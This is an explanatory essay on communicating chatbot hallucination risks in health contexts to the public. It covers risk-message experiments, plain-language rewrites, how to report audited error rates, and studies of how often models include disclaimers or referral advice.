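Decades of research on warnings about smoking, disease and other hazards suggests that when developers warn people about hallucination, they should also tell them what they can do about it. According to a theory called the Extended Parallel Process Model, people who hear about a danger judge how serious it is for them and whether they can do anything about it. If the danger seems serious and they see no useful response, they tend to avoid the subject. A meta-analysis of 127 papers found that messages designed to frighten people generally worked, but worked better when they included information on how to respond.

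If the woman with the sore knee reads only that chatbots can invent drug advice, she may stop using the chatbot or decide there's no point worrying. Adding "Ask a pharmacist before you take it" gives her something to do. The suggested step also has to be one that people can take. Some people in KFF's poll used AI because they couldn't get an appointment, so "see your doctor" would not help them much.

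The second idea, the mental models approach, is that a message has to fit how people think the hazard arises. Someone who believes that radon gas soaks permanently into the walls of a house may see no point in ventilating the house. Repeating that radon is dangerous won't help, because the fact they're missing is that fresh air removes it.

People picture AI in different ways. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), which collected metaphors from the public, about 10% of responses compared AI to a brain, 8% to a robot and 5% to a library. Another 3% compared it to a teacher, in one case because "it always has the answer". Someone who pictures a library will probably assume that a wrong answer came from a bad book. One respondent in Kelley and colleagues' survey never checked answers because they came "from existing data available on the web".

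Others think the user caused the error. In 4% of the comments in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students blamed prompts that were too long, incomplete or not specific enough. A patient who believes this may think a carefully worded question will get a safe answer.

Both pictures are partly right. Chatbots do search the web, bad sources do cause errors, and the Oxford trial showed how much can go wrong when a user leaves out a symptom. An explanation should therefore acknowledge what people already understand and add that a chatbot can give a false answer even when the question was clear and the sources were good.

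### An experiment with longer risk messages

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) drew on the mental models approach for a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses recorded in advance. They recruited 540 American adults online and excluded 40 who failed an attention check. The remaining 500 were in five randomly assigned groups. The experiment did not test the effect of adding a workable response to the threat.

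The comparison group of 116 people saw only a generic notice, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chatbot. The other 384 first worked through a series of cards. Each card named a risk, described it briefly, gave an example of a health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's reply. In one example, a user mentions starting a family with "my partner" and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

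Two of the four card groups read about general risks of language models, and the other two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also got cards explaining how models work, for example that they generate text from probabilities and that their sources are hard to trace. Zhou and colleagues expected both the health focus and the explanation to lower trust and to make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot.

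Everyone then read the same five conversations, about prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. GPT-5.2 had written the replies. Participants rated their agreement with 11 statements about trust, such as "I would not hesitate to use the information". They also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot or an ordinary search engine for each kind of task. One question measured their confidence in deciding when to use a chatbot for health.

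Average trust was 3.13 out of 5 in the comparison group and 2.73 in the card groups. The gap is just under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45), a moderate effect. People who saw the cards rated chatbots as less competent and less honest, and were less willing to depend on them, share information with them or follow their advice. Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones (d = −0.26, p = .021), although both sets used health examples.

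Explaining how models work did not significantly affect trust (p = .071). The estimated effect was a slight decrease, and a supplementary test just reached significance, so a small effect is possible. Neither the explanation nor the health focus made people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Average confidence was 3.97 in the comparison group and 3.85 in the card groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

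The experiment did not measure reliance. Participants did not have to decide whether to accept or reject an answer, and they had no chance to check one. The GPT-5.2 replies were also mostly cautious. The one on prediabetes, for example, suggested a detailed conversation with a doctor. Lower trust in such replies could mean that people had become sensibly careful, or that they would now ignore good advice.

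The comparison has other limits. The card groups spent time reading about risks and the comparison group didn't, so some people may have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. The general and health-specific cards came from different lists of risks, and the risks themselves could explain the difference in their effects. The cards covered privacy and bias as well as false answers, so the experiment can't show what a message about hallucination alone would do.

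### Who the messages affected, and for which tasks

Two multiple-choice questions measured what participants knew about AI. In the comparison group, those who knew least trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of people who knew more. The cards raised confidence only among people who already knew a lot, and lowered it among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

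Zhou and colleagues describe 15 of these exploratory tests in their methods and report 10 in their results. Three were significant, but with that many tests, one or two might reach significance by chance. The evidence is strongest for the link between knowledge and confidence (p = .001) and weaker for the links between knowledge and trust (p = .033) and between analytical thinking and confidence (p = .019).

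A fall in confidence may help people who know little about chatbots but feel sure they know when to rely on them. It could also leave them too unsure to use a correct answer.

The cards also shifted people's preference from chatbots towards ordinary search, but not equally for every task:

| Task | Change in preference for a chatbot over search (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Help with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | .008 |
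| Answering medical questions | −0.29 | .006 |
| Therapeutic mental health support | −0.25 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | −0.11 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | .596 |

Companionship was the only task for which people preferred a chatbot over search whether or not they had seen the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that lonely people value a quick reply without judgement, and that warnings about factual accuracy aren't relevant to that. A warning about invented doses may therefore have little effect on someone who uses a chatbot mainly for company.

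Participants' comments help explain why trust fell and confidence didn't rise. Many already knew that chatbots make mistakes, but one "did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts". Another had thought some of the replies were fine until the cards explained what was wrong with them. After reading the cards, which described the risk but gave little advice on handling it, many concluded that they should verify important information, but few wrote what they would verify or how.

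Some people drew the wrong conclusions from the examples. One thought a card about privacy showed an AI "able to pull a real person's medical records". Others decided the risks did not apply to them. One participant found the example replies much worse than any they had seen, and another attributed the difference to paying $20 a month for ChatGPT. A participant who had seen a chatbot give its sources rejected an explanation that seemed to rule this out. At the other extreme, one concluded that AI "can not be trusted".

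The results support making messages specific to health. The comments suggest including an action too, although the experiment didn't compare messages with and without one. The results are weaker evidence against explaining how models work, because Zhou and colleagues kept the wording of lists written for researchers and regulators, and a plainer explanation might do better.

### Rules for a plain explanation

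Developers often check plain language with a readability formula. Pal, Wangmo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI/LLMs for Plain Language Medical Information*, list several that researchers use on health information. One of the best known, the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, estimates the American school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

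A common target for patient information is a sixth-grade reading level (about age 11 to 12). The readability formula gives better scores to short sentences and short words, but it doesn't measure whether a message is useful. "AI can make mistakes" scores about grade 4, well within the target, but doesn't tell patients what to look for. Pal and colleagues found that only three of the 44 studies they reviewed had involved patients, so a good score is often used as a substitute for asking them.

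Their own plain-language summary uses mostly familiar words but is still vague. It warns of "incorrect or unreliable information in certain situations if the question is complex". The woman with the sore knee, who wants to know if she can take a common painkiller for a week, wouldn't think her question was complex.

A few rules follow from this and from the experiment:

- Describe the error with a verb, as in "can make up facts" or "can leave out a danger". If the word "hallucination" is useful because people will meet it in the news, put it after the description.
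- Mention omissions as well as inventions.
- Put the action next to the risk, and choose one that most users can take.
- Use a health example that resembles what people ask, then find out what they conclude from it.
- Don't write that the chatbot is "still learning". Readers may picture a child who will soon know better, or assume that it learns from each correction.
- Leave out "rarely" and "occasionally" unless an audit supports them.
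- Aim for a sixth-grade score, but don't remove a necessary word such as "pharmacist" to reach it.

### One explanation, three rewrites

Here is an invented but typical paragraph from a help page:

> This assistant uses a large language model, which writes answers by choosing words that are likely to come next. It may occasionally give false or made-up information, called a "hallucination". Users should be careful and check its answers where necessary.

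It scores about 16, the level of someone finishing a university degree. It is accurate except perhaps for "occasionally", which has no figure behind it. But a patient would need to know two technical terms to understand the risk, and would still have to guess when checking is "necessary". The shortest useful version might be:

> This chatbot can make up facts that sound true. Check any advice about medicines with a pharmacist before you act on it.

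This scores about 5 and fits on a phone screen. It names the risk and gives an action. It doesn't mention omissions, though, so the woman might look for a strange claim, find none and assume that the answer is complete. Someone asking about chest pain would also get no help from it, because it covers only medicines. A longer version fixes the first problem:

> This chatbot can give wrong advice that sounds right. It may make up a fact, or leave out something that matters. For example, it could fail to warn you that a painkiller is unsafe with another medicine you take. Before you start, stop or change a medicine, ask a pharmacist or doctor.

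Although it is more than twice as long, it also scores about 5. The example is close to a question people really ask. The last sentence helps whether the chatbot is right or wrong, because the pharmacist can correct a false assurance, and if the woman doubts a correct warning, she should still ask before she starts taking ibuprofen. Because of the length, some people will stop reading after the first sentence. Others may decide that the chatbot's only weakness is painkillers.

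A third version explains the cause:

> This chatbot builds its answers from words that are likely to go together, so its answers can be wrong even when it has searched the web. A wrong dose can look just like a right one, so check any dose against the leaflet or with a pharmacist.

This explanation scores about 4, so an account of how models work doesn't have to be hard to read. It is aimed at people who think of the chatbot as a library, and gives them a reason not to judge an answer by how well it reads. However, it simplifies how developers train models, and again doesn't mention omissions. Zhou and colleagues' results also give little reason to expect it to change what people do.

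The second rewrite is probably the best to show people before they first ask about a medicine. The explanation of how the chatbot works can go behind a link for people who want it. Neither has been tried on patients. A chatbot used mostly for symptoms or companionship would need a different example and a different action.

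## Giving the public an error rate

People who read that a chatbot can make up facts will probably want to know how often it does. A developer that has recently audited the chatbot's answers to a clearly defined set of questions, such as those about medicines, should usually publish the error rate as a count out of 100, with the date of the audit and what it covered. Without such an audit, the developer should say where errors are likely and avoid any word that suggests how often they happen.

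Most of the evidence on how to word a rate comes from studies of drug leaflets, disease risks and official statistics, not chatbots. The largest source is Making Numbers Meaningful, a project that reviewed experiments on presenting health numbers to lay people. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) compared the project's 1,119 findings on probabilities with existing advice on patient decision aids. It found strong support for some of that advice, such as avoiding words like "rare", but agreed that no single format suits every purpose.

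### What people understand by "rare"

In European drug leaflets, a "common" side effect affects between 1% and 10% of people and a "rare" one between 0.01% and 0.1%, but few patients read the words that way. When Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021) pooled studies of lay people in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, the average estimate was 10% for "rare" and 59% for "common". Individual estimates ran from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so some people gave "rare" a higher figure than others gave "common".

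Patients overestimate a risk less when they see a number instead of a word such as "rare", but they still overestimate it. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Patients who read that a side effect was "rare" put the risk at 18.0% on average, and those who saw the equivalent number put it at 2.1%. Both estimates are far above 0.1%, the official upper limit for "rare".

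Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, found strong evidence that the official words used in leaflets make a risk seem larger than the matching numbers do. A company might write "rarely" to reassure people, but if they read a chatbot's help page in the same way, the word would suggest an error rate of about 10% to the average reader and close to zero to some others. Other words can make a risk seem smaller, so a developer can't predict the effect of "occasionally" without testing it.

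Companies may also leave out numbers because they think people dislike them. In 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues examined, most people preferred numbers, either alone or with words. Ancker and colleagues considered the evidence on preferences weak overall, so this finding is little more than a reason to stop assuming that patients want only words.

### From an audit to a sentence

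In an invented example, a developer takes a random sample of 400 answers to real questions about medicines, and clinicians find 12 (3%) with an error that could harm someone who acted on it. Another sample of 400 would probably give a slightly different count, so the developer also calculates a 95% interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate, of about 1.7% to 5.2%.

The developer could report this result in several ways:

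| Wording | Drawback |
|---|---|
| "Harmful errors are rare" | Readers will disagree widely about what it means |
| "1 in 33 answers" | Likely to seem more frequent than 3 in 100 |
| "12 in 400 answers" | Hard to compare with an audit of a different size |
| "97% of answers are safe" | Likely to make the risk seem smaller, and claims more than the audit tested |
| "3.00% of answers" | Harder to remember, and suggests false precision |
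| "3 in every 100 answers" | Readers may think that 3 in 100 users come to harm |

The evidence against "1 in 33" is fairly good. In 16 of 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues considered, people saw a risk as larger or more worrying in the "1 in X" form. Percentages and counts out of 100 had about the same effect as each other, so "3%" would also work. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, favoured plain counts of people for explaining the benefits of statins.

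A fixed denominator also helps people compare figures. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, 2025) reports strong evidence that people work out differences between risks more easily from rates per 100 or 1,000 than from "1 in X". *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) describes a large study in which people remembered whole-number percentages best, and recall worsened with each added decimal place.

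The developer in the example might therefore write:

> In October 2026 we tested 400 of this chatbot's answers about medicines. About 3 in every 100 could have harmed someone who followed them. Before you start, stop or change a medicine, ask a pharmacist or doctor.

The phrase "could have harmed someone who followed them" is included because the audit counted faulty answers, not injuries. Many users will check or ignore the advice, so the share of users harmed should be lower.

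The text beside an error rate can change how large the rate seems. Ancker and colleagues found moderate evidence that stories about people who suffered an event make the event seem more likely, so readers might well overestimate the rate if the developer put the bromide case beside "3 in every 100". A single study suggests that describing ways to reduce a risk makes it seem smaller, but that is a weak reason to leave out the sentence about the pharmacist, which also gives people something to do.

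### Whether to show the range

Developers may worry that admitting doubt about the 3% will make people distrust it. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some saw only a figure, some a figure with a range, and others a figure with a vague caveat that it could be higher or lower.

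Across the four experiments, the range slightly lowered trust in the figure (d = −0.15) and barely changed trust in its source (d = −0.03). The vague caveat lowered trust in the figure by just over half a standard deviation (d = −0.55) and trust in the source by less (d = −0.21). Adding only "estimated" or "around" did not lower trust, but readers didn't notice any uncertainty. In a further test with 1,531 people on the BBC News website, readers trusted an unemployment rate of 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" no less than the figure alone.

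In a later experiment, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% slightly lowered trust in the number and had no effect on trust in the people who produced it. That range is proportionally about as wide as the one in the invented audit.

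These results may not fully apply to a company reporting on its own product. The figures in the experiments came from official or scientific sources, and readers might suspect a company of using a wide range to hide a bad result. Some people distrust ranges even from governments. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that 25–49% of participants in earlier studies saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

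A range can also confuse people who trust it. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* reports randomised trials in which adults read about a study of glasses. Adding a margin of error helped only a minority interpret the result, and made people think the evidence as a whole was weaker than it was.

The range should therefore be easy to find but need not be in the main message. A patient would have the same reason to ask a pharmacist whether the true rate was 2% or 5%. The developer could put this line directly underneath:

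> Because we checked only 400 answers, the true figure could be between about 2 and 5 in every 100.

### Many questions, and no errors found

A rate per answer can look reassuring to someone who asks a lot of questions. If each answer has a 3% chance of a potentially harmful error, it has a 97% chance of having none. For 30 independent questions, the chance of meeting at least one such error is

1 − 0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.60

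or about 60%. With the ends of the audit's interval in place of 3%, it is about 40% or 80%. Real questions aren't fully independent, because someone with one long-term illness asks about the same few medicines again and again. If the chatbot handles those medicines badly, this person may get several harmful answers while another user gets none. The average is still 0.9 errors per 30 questions.

A developer can add, "If 100 people each asked 30 questions, about 60 of them would get at least one answer like this." This wording keeps the denominator at 100 and helps a carer who asks something every day. But it will probably alarm people more than "3 in every 100", so the two figures should appear together.

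If an audit of 300 answers finds no harmful errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of finding none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. "We found no harmful errors" is true, but many readers will take it to mean that there are none. A fairer report is "We found no harmful errors in 300 answers, but up to about 1 in every 100 answers could still contain one."

### True numbers that mislead

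An overall error rate can hide a higher rate on the questions that matter most. Suppose that 300 of the 400 answers in the invented audit were about simple matters, such as how to store a medicine, and contained 3 harmful errors. The other 100 were about combining medicines or children's doses, and contained 9. The overall rate of 3% is correct, but the rate is 1% for the simple questions and 9% for the others. The woman with the sore knee, whose question is about combining medicines, would see "3 in every 100" when the rate for questions like hers is 9 in every 100.

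An error rate can also stay in use after the model it describes has been replaced, and the newer model isn't always better, as GPT-5's results with invented details showed. After an update, developers should mark the old rate as out of date until they have repeated the audit.

Claims of relative improvement, such as "half as many errors" or OpenAI's 71% fall in flagged answers, are especially persuasive but don't give the actual error rate. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that statements such as "cuts the risk in half" influence people more than the absolute difference does. Adding the starting rate may not correct this. In *Communicating clinical trial outcomes*, physicians judged a treatment more effective when they saw the relative reduction, even if they also saw the baseline risk.

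A claim that a new model makes half as many harmful errors may rest on very little evidence. If audits of 400 answers from each model found 24 harmful errors for the old model and 12 for the new one, the new model's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of the old model's to almost the same. "Down from about 6 to about 3 in every 100 answers" is better, with the size of both audits given alongside.

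Even a current, absolute figure doesn't tell people whether they would do better elsewhere. A 3% error rate would be a good reason to use a search engine instead if searching led to fewer harmful conclusions, and a poor one if it led to more. A fair comparison needs several things:

- The chatbot and the alternatives get the same questions from real users, and the results include any questions they decline.
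- Graders use one definition of a harmful error and don't know where each answer came from.
- Clinicians can ask follow-up questions and have a realistic amount of time. The hurried HealthTap replies in Shekar and colleagues' experiments would not be a fair standard.
- For search engines, researchers test what people conclude after searching, because a page of links isn't an answer. The Oxford trial did this with its control group.
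- The samples are large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 3% and 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 answers from each source.

A chatbot's error rate is more helpful when it is compared with the other options people have. A comparison with doctors is of limited use to someone who can't get an appointment and would otherwise use a search engine or nothing.

### The case against publishing a rate

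A developer could object that a chatbot's error rate depends largely on who picks the audit questions. A drug trial has a known number of patients who took a known dose, whereas a chatbot gets questions on any subject, in any wording, and a conversation can run to 20 messages with dozens of claims. *Communicating study results to our patients* describes a similar problem in medicine, where a figure for "your risk" can mislead because the patient doesn't know which group of people it came from. If this objection is right, developers should say where errors are likely without giving a rate.

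Zhou and colleagues give some support to telling the public where chatbots make errors. They point out that people use the same chatbot to understand a test report and to get advice on medication, with very different consequences if it is wrong. Because users often can't check the answer, they may have to decide whether to ask a chatbot that question at all, and a single overall error rate doesn't help them do that.

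Developers can measure an error rate if they define the task narrowly enough. For example, "Is it safe to take these medicines together?" is a recognisable type of question, so a developer can find everyone who asked it in October, take a random sample of their conversations and grade each one as a whole, including the follow-up messages.

The objection is convincing against a single error rate for an entire chatbot, because that rate would change whenever people started asking about different things. It is much weaker against a rate for questions about medicine combinations. It is somewhat stronger for conversations about symptoms, because the outcome depends heavily on what the user mentions and understands. An audit of the chatbot's text can't measure that, so the developer would need a trial with real users before publishing a rate.

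Saying where errors are likely also depends on counting. The developer in the example knows that combinations and children's doses are the weak points only because it compared 9 in 100 with 1 in 100. If it published the list without the numbers, readers would have to guess what "more likely to be wrong" meant, much as they do with "rare". The list does have one advantage, which is that it will probably stay correct for longer than the figures. The developer can publish both:

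> This chatbot is most likely to be wrong about combining medicines and about children's doses. In our October 2026 test, about 9 in every 100 answers on these subjects could have caused harm, compared with about 1 in every 100 answers to other questions about medicines.

The 9 comes from only 100 answers, so the developer should add that the true figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 16.

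## Standing notices and disclaimers

Few patients will look up an error rate on a help page, but they all see the chat window. The warnings there are short, and researchers often count different kinds under the same name. A standing notice is a fixed line in the interface that appears whatever the question. A disclaimer is an explicit statement within an answer that the chatbot is not a clinician or that its answer does not replace medical advice. Referral advice recommends seeing a professional but doesn't mention the chatbot's limits.

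| Message | Example | What the woman with the sore knee learns |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice | "AI can make mistakes." | Any answer on any subject could be wrong |
| Disclaimer | "I'm an AI, not a doctor." | No clinician wrote this answer |
| Referral advice | "Talk to your pharmacist first." | Someone else should look at her medicines |

None of these tells her that the chatbot may have overlooked her diuretic. The referral advice would help her most, because a pharmacist would probably notice the omission.

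### Wording and placement

In January 2026, the standing notice in ChatGPT read, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." The notice is short and true, but it is the same whether someone asks about a recipe or a child's medicine dose, so a parent has to work out which information is important and how to check it.

Google adds health disclaimers to some AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. It says the summaries tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. But in February 2026, the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported that Google did not deny that the disclaimer is missing when people first see the medical advice, or that it appears below the summary in a smaller, lighter font. Someone who reads only the first few lines would not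 see it.

### How often answers include a disclaimer

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou found that disclaimers have become rare in newer models (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). In spring 2025, they submitted 500 questions that patients commonly search for online and 1,500 medical images, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025. The images were mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin conditions, with prompts such as "What does my mammogram mean?"

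Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of the 2022 model's text answers. The average fell to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements about the model's limits, such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and excluded advice to consult a physician.

The type of question mattered as well:

| Type of question | GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model | All models, 2022 to 2025 |
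|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and treatment | 27.3% | 14.1% |
| Mental health | 80.7% | 12.6% |
| Test results | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| Emergencies | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Medicine safety and interactions | 0.3% | 2.5% |

The decline in disclaimers is measured from a single model, and more than 60% of that model's disclaimers were in answers about mental health. It almost never included one in answers about medicines, so the decline made little difference to patients asking about drug interactions.

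For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% for the 2023 models to 1.05% for the 2025 models, but the second figure looks wrong. One of the four 2025 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, included a disclaimer with 68.8% of chest X-rays and more than a quarter of the other images. Averaging the four models equally would give about 10%.

The researchers queried every model through developer access, which lets software send questions to a model directly. Their results therefore do not include the standing notices in consumer apps or the effect of any hidden instructions those apps add.

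### Why a later audit found so much more advice

A later audit seems to show the opposite. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 short cases, nearly all about mental health conditions. They wrote each case as a clinician's notes, a relative's description and a patient's hurried message. They then paired each version with each of five questions, such as whether the model would recommend any medicines, and sent every combination to 41 models three times. Of the 35,055 answers, 85% recommended consulting a professional and 11% included a disclaimer.

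An answer that ends "talk to your doctor about this" counts towards the 85%, but Sharma and colleagues would not have counted it. The 11% is therefore the figure to compare with their 0.97%, and most of it comes from a minority of models. Twenty-one of the 41 models included a disclaimer in fewer than 2% of their answers, so the typical model in the audit was much like the 2025 models in the earlier study.

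The differences between models are clear in their answers to patients:

| Model | Recommended a professional | Included a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 93% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 28% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 4% |

The two Qwen models come from the same developer, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will keep its disclaimers.

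The questions also differed between the studies. Flathers and colleagues asked only about mental health, a topic on which Sharma and colleagues also found more disclaimers than average. Each message in the Flathers study described a person and asked for a recommendation, which may lead to more disclaimers than a typical search query does. Both studies used developer access, so neither shows what people see in the apps.

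The 85% figure for referral advice is less certain than the 11% figure for disclaimers. A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did the counting, and people checked 200 of the answers. People found referral advice in 74% of those answers, while the model found it in 85%. The model and the people agreed more closely on disclaimers.

Patients and relatives got more warnings than clinicians did. Models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to patients and relatives and 66% of answers to clinicians, and included disclaimers in 14% and 6% respectively. This difference is mostly sensible, since a psychiatrist doesn't need advice to see a psychiatrist. But the clinician versions also used abbreviations and technical terms, and the audit can't separate the effect of that style from the effect of the role. A patient who copies phrases from her discharge letter might therefore get fewer warnings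 than one who uses her own words.

Disclaimers can also go uncounted when a study rates them on the same scale as referral advice. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, sent 227 questions from real patients to four models and rated the 908 answers on a single scale, from no disclaimer to urgent referral. They recorded only the highest level in each answer, so the results omit any disclaimer in an answer that also recommends a doctor. Referral advice appeared in 97% of answers.

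The study is more useful for showing that referral advice can match the urgency of the question. Only 4 of the 160 answers to high-urgency questions lacked explicit advice to see a professional, and 15 of the 308 answers to low-urgency questions told the patient to get help urgently. Reis and colleagues did not check whether the rest of each answer was correct.

Small changes in a test can also change how often disclaimers appear. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, which covers Kawasaki disease, a serious childhood illness, found a disclaimer or referral advice in about 70% of GPT-4o's answers with one style of prompt and in 1.3% with another. Results for images also conflict. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* reports disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning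 and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on back pain, found that ChatGPT 5 included disclaimers in most or all of its text answers but in none of its answers about images. A developer can't rely on any of these figures for its own product, and needs to count disclaimers and referral advice separately in the app its patients use.

### Disclaimers don't mark the dangerous answers

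If only some answers carry disclaimers, patients may assume those are the ones to worry about. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, tested whether disclaimers would work as such a sign. They gave the free versions of both chatbots ten invented eye problems, five times each, and judged whether each answer could cause harm. They found potential harm in 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's.

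For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often answers about a problem included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Four of the problems show every combination:

| Eye problem | DeepSeek R1 answers with a disclaimer | Potentially harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stye | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dry eye | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Sudden double vision | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
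| Damage to the surface of the eye | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A patient who treated the disclaimer as a danger sign would have worried about dry eye and felt safe with sudden double vision. ChatGPT-4o was slightly worse in this respect, because its answers tended to be more harmful for the problems where disclaimers were less common. Ten problems are too few to measure a correlation well, and the researchers judged the harm themselves. But the result matches the low rate of disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues found for medicines and emergencies, where a wrong answer can do serious damage. In a homeopathy foundation's study, *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) also had the impression that disclaimers depended more on the chatbot than on how serious the complaint was.

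Disclaimers were fairly common in the eye study, appearing in 41% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 58% of DeepSeek R1's. This may be because the researchers used the consumer versions, or because they asked for a diagnosis, which invites the reply "I can't diagnose you".

### What people do after a disclaimer

Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa raised the same problem before chatbots did. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) describes a 2020 study in which 32 people read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated assistants. Every answer could have harmed the patient in the question. For example, a person taking a blood thinner who asked what to take for a headache got a list that included aspirin and Advil, a brand of ibuprofen. Half of the answers ended with a disclaimer that the information was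 "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

People said they would contact a health professional after 19 of the 64 answers with a one-sentence disclaimer (30%), compared with four of the 64 without it (6%). Even with the disclaimer, they chose something else 45 times. Across all the answers, people chose to follow the harmful advice 54 times, and the researchers do not report that the disclaimer made this less likely.

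The disclaimer also changed how people saw the product. One participant liked it because "real companies always have a disclaimer", and some others thought it made the assistant seem more professional. Another thought the company was protecting itself. Most saw it as a reminder not to follow the advice automatically. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since it used scripted voices and few participants, who reported only what they would do.

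Later experiments on written AI text found less effect. *Always Check Important Information!* (2025) reports three of them. In the third, with 512 people, a basic disclaimer made no difference. Texts describing either the AI's limitations or its strengths made people rate the content as more credible.

*Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (Henestrosa, 2025) describes the first two experiments in detail. In the first, 341 people found an article about equally credible whether they had read about the AI's strengths or its limitations. In the second, 409 people read an article about the harm done by fat-shaming. Reading about the AI's limitations, rather than a basic description, made them rate an AI author as less credible but had no clear effect on how credible they found the article. People may well respond to a chatbot in the same way, agreeing that it can be wrong but still accepting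 its answer.

These results probably show the effect of a warning that people notice, because the second experiment excluded participants who couldn't correctly answer questions about what they had read, including the disclaimer. In an ordinary app, more people would miss it. However, the participants were reading general articles, and someone deciding whether to take a tablet may pay more attention.

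A warning about limitations could make a text more credible because it sounds honest. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a small survey by a school student, found some signs of this. One of its 52 participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The survey also compared small print, bold text and a banner at the top, and found no significant difference in how much people felt the disclaimer had influenced them. That measure is weak, however, because people reported an average influence of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer.

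Neither the health study by Denecke and Gabarron nor the one by Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of a notice or disclaimer, so neither settles the question.

### A disclaimer on every answer, or only on some

Sharma and colleagues want a mandatory disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is, how much harm an error could do and how likely the user is to misunderstand. In MIT News, Pat Pataranutaporn, one of the researchers behind the HealthTap experiments, similarly argues that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to think more critically. A disclaimer on every answer would also fix the problem in the eye study, because a missing disclaimer could no longer make a dangerous answer look safe.

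Bickmore and colleagues argue for using warnings sparingly, and only when someone is looking for medical advice to act on. They worry about habituation, where people stop noticing or responding to a warning because they have seen it so often. Some of their participants said they would stop taking the disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time, and might give up on the assistant. Research on other products has also found that people who know a product well pay less attention to its warnings.

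Patients are therefore likely to become habituated to chatbot disclaimers, but nobody seems to have followed them for weeks or months to measure this. Bickmore and colleagues tested only first impressions. Todkar reports possible "banner blindness" because average influence was 3.11 with a banner above AI information and 3.12 with no disclaimer, but a difference of 0.01 is not evidence of banner blindness.

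In the invented audit of 400 answers about medicines, 12 answers contained a potentially harmful error, so a disclaimer on every answer would appear on 388 that had no such error. Patients would mostly learn that ignoring it does no harm. But 9 of the 12 errors were in the 100 answers about combining medicines or children's doses. A disclaimer on only those answers would appear a quarter as often and still cover three-quarters of the potentially harmful errors.

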